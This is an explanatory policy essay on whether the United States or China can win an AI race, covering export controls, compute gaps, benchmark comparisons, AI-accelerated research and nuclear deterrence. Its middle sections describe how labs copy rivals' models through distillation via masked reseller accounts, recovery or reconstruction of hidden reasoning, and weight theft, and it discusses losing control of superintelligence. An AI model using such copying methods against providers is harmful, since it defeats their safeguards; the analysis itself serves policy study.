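# Can the United States or China win an AI race, and would a decisive advantage concentrate power?

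## The US–China contest in AI and what winning it would mean

The United States and China develop most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence, and since about 2017 a growing number of American officials and technology executives have described the two countries as being in a race. This framing implies that one country can win, and if the prize is large enough, nearly any sacrifice for speed, such as weaker safety rules, starts to seem justified. But people have meant at least four different things by "winning", and an argument that works for one can fail for another.

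Much of the dispute concerns AI more capable than today's products. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at almost every cognitive task. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the gap between superintelligence and humans might resemble the gap between humans and frogs. Some researchers think AGI would lead quickly to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid progress in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then speeds up the research further.

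None of these terms has a precise definition. Rendall and colleagues note that a few writers think AGI already exists. The Trump administration has begun to use "super intelligence" as a general name for AI. When the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a new rule in November, it used "super intelligence (SI) chips" to mean the advanced processors that now go into AI data centres. This usage does not imply that machines outthink people.

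### Who competes, and with what

Private companies build most American AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are at the front, Meta competes with them, and Nvidia designs the chips that most of the industry wants. The government spends far less. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, against more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. The government influences AI through what it buys, permits and forbids, but the companies do not always go along. In late 2025 and early 2026 Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, even while its Claude model was supporting American operations in Iran. Any American lead in AI is therefore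 held by a handful of companies and a government that have not settled who is in charge.

The main Chinese developers are younger companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, together with the internet giants Alibaba and ByteDance. They have often released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These businesses have interests of their own, but Segal sees little question that the Chinese Communist Party is in command. The party sets the long-term strategy and steers private effort towards it, and under a policy of military-civil fusion it speeds technology with both civilian and military uses to the People's Liberation Army. Segal counts the stability of this arrangement among China's advantages.

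America's greatest strength is in compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. By Segal's figures, in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing performance in clusters of AI chips, and China had 15 per cent. The two countries are closer in talent. The United States attracts the most gifted researchers, but China trains almost half of the world's top tier. The United States has far more capital. The Chinese developer Zhipu has raised about $2 billion from all its funding rounds and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. China has the advantage in energy. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in which the company argues for an American lead, still acknowledges that Chinese labs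 have cheap and abundant power, plenty of data and world-class researchers, and identifies compute and money as their weaknesses.

The compute gap is partly due to export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before sending specified goods or technology abroad. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. These limit the chips that Chinese labs can buy now and that Chinese factories can make later. The crucial machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) treats denying China those machines as Washington's most potent move. The Trump administration, however, has authorised exports of the H200, one of Nvidia's advanced chips.

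Chinese companies have found ways round the controls. Some chips are smuggled in. Anthropic reports that federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. A simpler method is to rent time on chips in a data centre abroad, such as in Malaysia, which until recently was not clearly illegal. No chip enters China, and BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that this remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

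The rule of November 2026 targets this practice, though it is too early to know how well it works. It requires a licence for covered chips bound for any data centre in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or some twenty other restricted places. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if their use changes, and that shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences as well.

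The claim that the controls have held back China's compute is fairly well supported. Anthropic makes this claim, though it competes with the Chinese labs and so has an interest in the matter. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to monitor the security side of trade with China, reached the same conclusion in its November 2026 report, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). The controls' effect on the quality of Chinese models is harder to judge, since those models still trail the American ones by months rather than years.

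### How the race idea took hold

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a New Generation AI Development Plan that aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The publication Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to this document, and American companies soon made use of those fears. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up; one official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data, warned that limits on technology such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) examined the danger that talk of a race could by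 itself encourage corner-cutting on safety and make conflict more likely.

The National Security Commission on AI brought the idea into government. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it, and many of its members were industry insiders. In 2021 it warned that the country was unprepared and asked for more research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Export controls followed in October 2022. A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and officials in the Biden White House became increasingly concerned with AGI. Transformer describes three beliefs that spread among them: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Anyone who held all three would want to stop China by restricting its access to chips, and would think there was very little time to do it.

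Two 2024 essays made the best-known case for winning the race. In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies build powerful AI quickly while denying rivals the chips, then offer authoritarian states a share in the benefits if they liberalised. In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission then recommended, in its 2024 report to Congress, a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI).

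The Trump administration kept the idea of an AI race but changed its goal. Its 2025 AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", opens with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and calls for fewer rules and wider use of American technology. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. Politicians in both parties have used the language of a race. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples from the Republican senator Ted Cruz, the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who argued that moving too slowly on military AI is a greater risk than fielding AI whose aims do not quite match those of its users. In September 2026 Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (reprinted in Homeland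 Security News Wire's *Trump on AI*). Read literally, the slogan is a tautology and does not specify what there is to win.

*When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how the industry promoted the idea of a US–China AI race. The article in Transformer largely rests on this paper. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, pressed for a larger Pentagon budget to counter China and won large contracts in the same years. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models ran a website, with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission to the Action Plan mentions China more than thirty times and ties it to every proposal, including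 looser copyright rules for training data. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the race framing a critical asset for American AI companies, and on this evidence that is hard to dispute.

The story may still be true, and those who tell it may believe it. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and Alvin Graylin, a critic of current policy, grants in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the concerns behind it are genuine. Some of the officials behind the 2022 controls do not fit the picture of a sales campaign. Jason Matheny, for example, had earlier researched risks to human survival at Oxford. After his essay, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that is now said to manage over $1.5 billion, much of it in energy, chips and data centres. Someone who believed the essay would have made the same investments, so they do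 not show that he was insincere. Critics have financial ties too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is among the organisations it names as having shaped Biden's policy.

Companies lobbying on chip controls use the goal of winning the AI race to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls so that America stays ahead, while Nvidia calls the controls misguided because, in its view, America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Each company defines winning in a way that suits its business. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the race to dominance a "dangerous fiction", disputes in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* that Beijing has entered such a race at all. Yet *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which he finds it plausible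 that AI could at some point let the leading country consolidate its advantage indefinitely. The critics have therefore not refuted the strongest version of the claim, that a lead in AI could become permanent, and it needs to be examined on its merits.

### Four meanings of winning

The simplest way to win is to reach a milestone first. The Action Plan invokes the space race, which had one in the Moon landing. Arbel and Tokson reply that AI has no equivalent. AGI is the usual candidate, but some serious writers claim it has already arrived while others expect it decades from now, so the two governments are unlikely to agree on who reached it or when. Reaching a milestone first also matters only for what it leads to. If the writers who say AGI exists are right, an American company presumably built it first, and China is still competing.

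A second meaning of winning is holding a lead. A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the capability that the leader has today, and its size depends on whether one compares models, compute, adoption or military use. A country could be a year ahead in the quality of its models and behind in using them. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to be 12 to 24 months ahead in frontier capabilities by 2028. In the same paper, it writes that calling the competition a "race" "can give the false impression that there is a finish line", and it expects an "ongoing contest for advantage" instead. It also refers to a race for compute and a chance to "lock in" the lead, which is not entirely consistent with that view. In an ongoing contest, a lead ordinarily has to be won again every year. Anthropic thinks this one could last because more compute allows more experiments, which yield better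 methods, and because AI models increasingly help to build their successors. If that is wrong, the contest would still be ongoing, but the lead could not be locked in.

For David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser in the White House, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack" of chips, software and models. A country would win in this sense by spreading its AI through its own economy and those of other countries. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* likens this kind of economic contest to securing oil, and the military kind to building nuclear weapons. A country could win the economic contest with second-best models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that this could happen. It says Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good,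 and it regards their release as a deliberate strategy to make the world dependent on them. It compares them with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which small rural carriers bought because it was affordable and worked. Anthropic counters that businesses have adopted these models less than the closed American ones. The committee concedes that much of the use is hard to track, so neither claim is easy to check. Anthropic accepts that faster adoption and cheap exports could outweigh the disadvantage of weaker models.

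These two aims can lead to opposite policies. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. A shipment of Nvidia chips to Shanghai is therefore a small American win by his definition, but anyone who cares about the lead in models will think it helps China.

The fourth meaning gives the race its urgency. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, for a degree of superiority, technological and otherwise, "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, which quotes the definition, observes that advocates of racing rarely use the phrase; Amodei, for example, writes of "robust military superiority". Under Bostrom's definition, a country could have the advantage and choose not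 to use it, but the advantage must hold over everyone, including a rival with a nuclear arsenal.

A decisive advantage is very different from first-mover advantage, the benefit that a company or country gets from arriving early, such as loyal customers or standards that suit its products. Even a successful first mover leaves its competitors in business, and first movers can lose their lead. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson expect early arrival to count for little in AI because users switch between models according to price and convenience.

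A decisive strategic advantage would go beyond superpower status. A superpower can coerce weaker states around the world, but another superpower can deter it. The closest historical case is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb after 1945. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes a letter in which the writer Dan Wang argues that Chinese labs follow the American ones closely, so unless the advantage is "decisive immediately", the United States may be no more able to keep a monopoly on superintelligence than it was to keep one on the bomb. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the Lowy article, adds that having the bomb first mattered enormously in the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made so much difference in the Cold War.

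If, as Wang suggests, the advantage would lapse once the rival caught up, the winner could make its victory last only by using the advantage before then. Arbel and Tokson write that this would mean conquering the rival, destroying its capacity for AI research and monitoring it indefinitely, or threatening it with annihilation until it submits. They add, reasonably, that politicians who have this in mind should say so.

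If a country had done any of these things to all its rivals, the result might be what Bostrom calls a *singleton*: a world order with a "single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A singleton is a way of organising the whole world, whereas a decisive strategic advantage is a position one actor holds. Either can exist without the other, since the holder of an advantage may hold back or squander it, and the definition allows states to form a singleton by agreement.

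### The argument for racing to a decisive advantage

Amadori and colleagues call the belief that AI will give its first developer this kind of power the "dominance doctrine". In their reconstruction, AI takes over AI research and progress compounds, so even a small lead grows until nobody can close it. The leader then uses its AI to develop military technology, including weapons and defences that no rival can match, and can neutralise its opponents or force them to stop their own AI programmes. The doctrine assumes that people remain in control of the superintelligence throughout. If they lose control, no country wins, and Rendall and colleagues consider this the only danger of an AI race without precedent in earlier arms races.

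Most advocates want something beyond power for its own sake. They think an American victory would be good, or at least much better than a Chinese one. Put together, their case rests on four premises:

1. One country can gain a lead in AI and keep it.
2. It can turn that lead into dominance, even over a rival with nuclear weapons.
3. The rival cannot prevent this, whether by catching up, by sabotage or by going to war first.
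4. The outcome is better than one in which nobody wins.

The argument needs all four premises. The first three concern what is possible, so evidence can bear on them fairly directly. The fourth is a value judgement, but it is connected to the others because the less power rivals have over the winner, the more the outcome depends on whoever controls the winner.

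## Whether a lead in AI can be kept

The case for racing depends on the premise that one country can gain and keep a lead in AI. The United States already leads in model quality, so the dispute is over whether it can keep that lead. Chinese developers have stayed within 14 months of the American frontier since 2023 with a fraction of the chips. Some writers conclude that leads in AI do not last. Others think China stays close only with American help and would fall further behind without it.

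### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, scores models on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do). Every frontier model on the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have reached the same scores as American models an average of seven months later. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

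Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers do not release the weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model). From January 2026 the best open-weight models lagged by four months on average, or 8 points on the index. An earlier version of the comparison put the lag at three months, or 7 points. These figures do not measure the gap between the United States and China. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, but the comparison leaves out closed Chinese models and includes open models from everywhere else.

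Two government bodies have tested Chinese models, and they disagree about the trend. The UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025, the institute had put the gap at six to ten months. Its result covers only cyber tasks, which NDTV does not mention, so it may not hold for AI in general.

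The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on software, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning as well as cybersecurity. It placed the model eight months behind the leading American models, at about the level of GPT-5, and found that the gap was widening. DeepSeek had claimed that its model roughly matched American models much newer than GPT-5. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda and notes that an index kept by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, showed a fairly steady gap. Some of the disagreement may come from timing, because the gap shrinks when a strong Chinese model comes out and grows again with the next American one.

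Comparisons in percentages are less useful because they depend on how difficult the test is. In October 2026 analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model only 3 per cent behind, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, as Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports. They used a benchmark called LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. A month later the leading American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading Chinese one 47, a gap of 28 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. New models had come out in between, and Artificial Analysis had changed its method in a way that slightly lowered the Chinese scores. But scores also bunch together once the leading models can answer most of a test's questions, however long the follower took to reach that level.

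Developers' own benchmark results call for even more caution. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published 35 benchmark results, and the model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compares these results with the Artificial Analysis index, where Kimi K3 came third, behind two other American models. Third place was still a very good result for a model that anyone can download.

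All these comparisons use models that the public can see. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argued in December 2026 that this understates the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often withhold their best models for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. The author would add about two months to the lead for this, but the article's headline estimate of six to seven months does not include them. The adjustment is a guess, but some evidence supports it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, learned that Anthropic had finished training three models between July and October 2026 and released none of them, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

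### How a follower catches up

ChinaTalk also compares the Chinese labs to a cyclist who keeps up with much less effort by riding in the leader's slipstream. It estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind the United States without this "drafting", which takes several forms in AI.

The simplest way for a trailing lab to catch up is to learn what has worked elsewhere. A lab at the frontier pays for many experiments that fail, and a lab that hears about the successful ones can skip the rest. Companies and universities publish much of this knowledge, and researchers take more of it with them when they change jobs. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that trade-secret law can protect particular information but does not stop people from using their general skill and experience at a new employer. He also reports that developers openly released about 66 per cent of the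 large general-purpose models of 2023, up from 44 per cent a year earlier.

Repeating an achievement also gets cheaper with time. By Abiri's figures, training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. Training materials get cheaper too. Frontier labs pay a premium for the newest datasets and for simulated environments in which a model practises tasks, but ChinaTalk reports that sellers often offer these more widely, and far more cheaply, some months later. A lab that can wait therefore gets the same training for less money.

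Distillation is more direct. It means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. The follower opens thousands of accounts with the leader's service, often through resellers who hide where the customers are. It sends tasks that require the skills it wants, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It can then improve the copy by training it to solve problems whose solutions a computer can check.

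In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed distillation campaigns by Chinese labs totaling about 16 million exchanges with its models. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of them and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps. ChinaTalk describes a campaign by Alibaba, disclosed in September, of 151 million exchanges. Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. Much of the public evidence comes from the companies whose models they are accused of copying.

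Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to defend themselves by hiding their models' full reasoning, because a copying model can learn much more from it than from the final answer. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says that its own testers, who used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts, now succeed in under 1 per cent. ChinaTalk doubts that this will be enough. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved dramatically when trained on the reconstructions. Coding is especially hard to protect because developers have to see how a model edits files and runs tests, and a Chinese lab can learn from those actions without seeing the reasoning behind them.

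A state could also obtain a whole model at once by stealing its weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite a five-level security scale. A company at the top level could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and they do not expect a quick fix to raise companies to level four or five. A thief would still need chips to run the model and skilled people to improve it. Even so, Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research group Forethought, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China could take most of it overnight by theft or copying.

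Smuggled and rented chips let Chinese labs do more with what they know, though they don't give those labs American research. Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. If the export rule of November 2026 works, it should cut off much of this access.

The estimate of 13 to 14 months draws on work by the Institute for Progress, which also estimated China's remote access to chips. The institute estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the seven months Epoch observes.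 ChinaTalk instead starts with Epoch's seven months and adds what China gains from drafting.

The agreement between the two calculations is only mildly reassuring, because both use the same figure for distillation. That figure rests on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with copying its R1 model into smaller ones. Chinese labs might also depend less on American models than the figure implies, if they use their compute more efficiently. ChinaTalk rejects this explanation, arguing that labs with more compute can run more experiments and so should find more efficiency tricks, and that Chinese discoveries spread to American labs too. I think these arguments are a good reason to doubt that Chinese labs are more efficient, though they are not measurements.

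The new defences and the export rule may soon provide a better test. If Chinese progress depends heavily on American models and chips, the gap should widen as access to both shrinks. There are early signs that it is widening. Reuters reported that Zhipu had delayed releases for lack of chips, and Tom's Hardware relayed an estimate that the gap could grow to about nine months, from three to six. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. Only the homegrown part would survive if the United States cut China off or stopped advancing.

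A lab that copies another's models gets closer to matching them but needs its own advances to surpass them, much as a cyclist who is drafting stays behind the leader. China's ability to copy is therefore a strong reason to doubt that the American lead will become very large, but a much weaker reason to expect China to take the lead.

### The argument that leads do not last

Abiri makes the fullest case against what he calls the durable lead assumption. Its defenders usually give three reasons why an early lead should last: frontier AI needs data centres that few can afford, export controls keep the best chips from China, and customers who have built their work around one company's AI find it hard to switch. Abiri answers that the gap collapsed anyway. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 per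 cent in January 2024 and by 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The United States had about ten times China's computing infrastructure during this period and, in 2024, nearly twelve times its private investment in AI.

These figures are accurate, but percentage scores have a ceiling, so MMLU could hardly show a wide gap once both countries' models answered most of its questions correctly. The top American model still led by 2.7 per cent in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, according to Caixin Global (2026), and no Chinese model has yet reached the frontier on Epoch's index.

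Abiri's evidence on chips is also mixed. He cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which the firms affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But patents do not supply the chips needed to train models, and Chinese factories still make few advanced ones. His best example is DeepSeek, which he says matched one of OpenAI's best models in January 2025 with about $6 million in training costs, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors. However, the $6 million figure comes from DeepSeek's report on an earlier model, V3, and Abiri acknowledges that the full development cost was probably much higher.

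His conclusion that advantages last for months rather than decades fits the record so far. It weakens the case for racing but doesn't defeat it, because Abiri accepts that even a year of superiority might justify the race if it brought decisive benefits. Someone who expects the winner to use its advantage quickly can still argue for racing to gain a short lead, provided that the lead is large enough.

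### Why compute could widen the gap

Estimates of the American advantage in compute vary partly because they compare different things. Segal and Parrack compare whole countries, and put the advantage at about five to one (for May 2025) and nine to one respectively. The Institute for Progress compares the top labs and puts it at 16 to one. Anthropic cites a study that expects 11 to one if Washington tightens its controls, which it may not do.

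Anthropic expects the gap in computing power between the United States and China to grow. It cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei's chips provide 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Nvidia's figure leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. China also struggles to make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips fast enough to keep them busy. Anthropic concludes that its target of a 12-to-24-month US lead is achievable. Anthropic has a stake in the matter, but its claim about Chinese chip production does not depend on its own data.

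A lead in time grows slowly with an advantage in compute, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. If a 16-fold advantage, which is four doublings, yields 13 months, as the Institute for Progress estimates, then each doubling adds a little over three months, and the nine-to-one advantage would yield about ten. A 24-month lead would then take, roughly, an advantage of well over a hundred to one. ChinaTalk's estimate of the gap without drafting falls near the bottom of Anthropic's range, so the lower half of that range looks attainable if the United States could stop most of the copying, but the upper half would take more than that.

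Anthropic argues that a compute advantage compounds, especially once AI does much of the research. Companies used to be able to turn money into research only as fast as they could hire scientists. If AI can do the scientists' work, whoever has the most chips will have the most research labour.

Extra compute speeds up research by less than the ratio of chips suggests, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The ratio of compute between the countries is nine to one, but American companies do not pool their chips. China could in principle pool its own, which Parrack treats as one of the main objections to his argument. He also points out that compute would matter even if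 the two countries had equally good models, because the United States could run about nine times as many copies of them.

### Whether AI research has begun to feed on itself

AI that helps with research can cause an intelligence explosion only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Otherwise, progress jumps to a faster pace and stays there.

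Up to September 2026, the public record looked more like a single jump in the pace of progress than a continuing acceleration. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Since September 2024 the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. If AI had been speeding up its own development in a way that showed in released models, the line should have curved upwards.

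METR published an investigation of Anthropic on 5 November, after its researchers had spent about 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the speed-up was 1.9 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. METR attributed about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain.

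The two findings can both be right. The commentator thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a review of the report, that the acceleration becomes clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. Epoch had no access to those models.

METR's result is the best evidence so far that AI speeds up AI research, but it does not show an intelligence explosion. People direct the work at Anthropic and use AI mainly as an assistant. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months but, according to Infobae, had little confidence in this. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic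 co-founder, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. His worry is reasonable if followers learn from leaders.

It is also unclear how much of the speed-up the United States could keep for itself. Chinese developers say their own models already speed up their research, and Anthropic complains that these developers use American models for this too.

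### What a lead in months is worth

Faster progress increases a leader's relative advantage even if the lead stays the same length. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every d months. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is then 2^(L/d), where L is the lead in months. With a six-month lead and a doubling time of four months, the ratio is 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. If progress doubled in speed, cutting the doubling time to two months, the same lead would give a ratio of 2^(6/2), or 8.

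When the leader speeds up, the follower has to speed up too to stay six months behind. If only the leader doubled its pace, the follower would go from six months behind to nine after a year and 15 after two. A lab that copies each new American model after a fixed delay can avoid falling further behind in time, because it also gains from American acceleration. Its lag in months would hold steady while the gap in capability grew, so an accurate report that China is "still only six months behind" could be misleading.

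The measure that people most often describe as doubling is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A ratio of 8 might mean that the leader's AI can do a day's work where the follower's can do an hour's. This does not make the leader eight times as powerful. The follower's engineers may be able to split a day's work into hour-long pieces and check each one. But a shorter horizon may be no use for other tasks, such as finding an undiscovered flaw. Power also depends on how many copies of a model a country can run and on what its factories and institutions can do with the results.

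The size of the gap between the same models depends on the scale used to measure it. On Epoch's index, which rises 14 points a year, a seven-month lead is about 8 points, and it would be about 16 if progress were twice as fast. On a measure that doubles every four months, the leader's score would be about 3.4 times the follower's, or about 11 times if progress were twice as fast. Neither scale measures what one country could do to another.

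### How large a lead dominance would need

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a lead large enough for dominance is less likely than advocates of racing assume. They imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. Advocates seem to expect that at some level AI will give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone below, even a rival just one level down. But progress may be so continuous that a decisive advantage requires, for example, level 30 against a rival's level 15. Reaching a level first would then matter little without a very long lead.

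The paper argues that such a lead would be hard to build because pushing the frontier forward costs more than catching up, and because rivals can distil or steal what the leader has made. A rival that saw itself falling far behind could also turn to sabotage. The paper does not treat these arguments as conclusive. For instance, AI might help companies secure their models, and better algorithms might keep producing large gains.

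Nobody seems to know how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recalls asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be, and getting no clear answer. In practice, she writes, the answer seems to be "the larger, the better". Without an agreed threshold, officials can disagree about whether a seven-month lead means safety or defeat.

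The obvious objection to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum is that an intelligence explosion could carry the leader through many levels before anyone caught up. They reply that a decisive advantage requires someone to remain in control of the AI, and that very rapid, less cautious progress makes losing control more likely. This is a serious reason to doubt that a country would end up dominant, but it does not show that the lead would stay small, and it would not reassure a government that trusted its own engineers. A country could still get very far ahead if its AI sped up its AI research and it had stopped its rival from copying the results. METR's findings make the first condition more plausible than it was in September, while the second would require much better security than American labs have now.

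## Whether a lead in AI can defeat a nuclear-armed rival

If the United States or China got far ahead in AI, it would still have to turn better models into power over the other. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, advocates of racing expect economic and technological superiority to bring military superiority. In "Situational Awareness," Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition routed a large Iraqi army and lost only a few hundred soldiers.

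Iraq, however, had no nuclear weapons. China has hundreds and the United States has thousands, so whichever country led in AI would face a rival that could destroy its cities. Writers have proposed three ways the leader could overcome this threat. A military breakthrough could let it destroy the rival's nuclear weapons or stop them in flight. Cyber operations could prevent the rival from launching them. Or the leader's economy could grow so fast that the rival no longer mattered much, even with nuclear weapons.

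### What a nuclear deterrent prevents

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would cancel the effects of nuclear weapons. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published by the research organisation RAND, he argues that nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them on an enemy's population without first defeating its army. To deter an attack, a state needs only a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own.

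North Korea is his main example. It has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 per cent of America's. Before 1945, such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Its nuclear arsenal now makes it quite safe from invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make North Korea give up its own.

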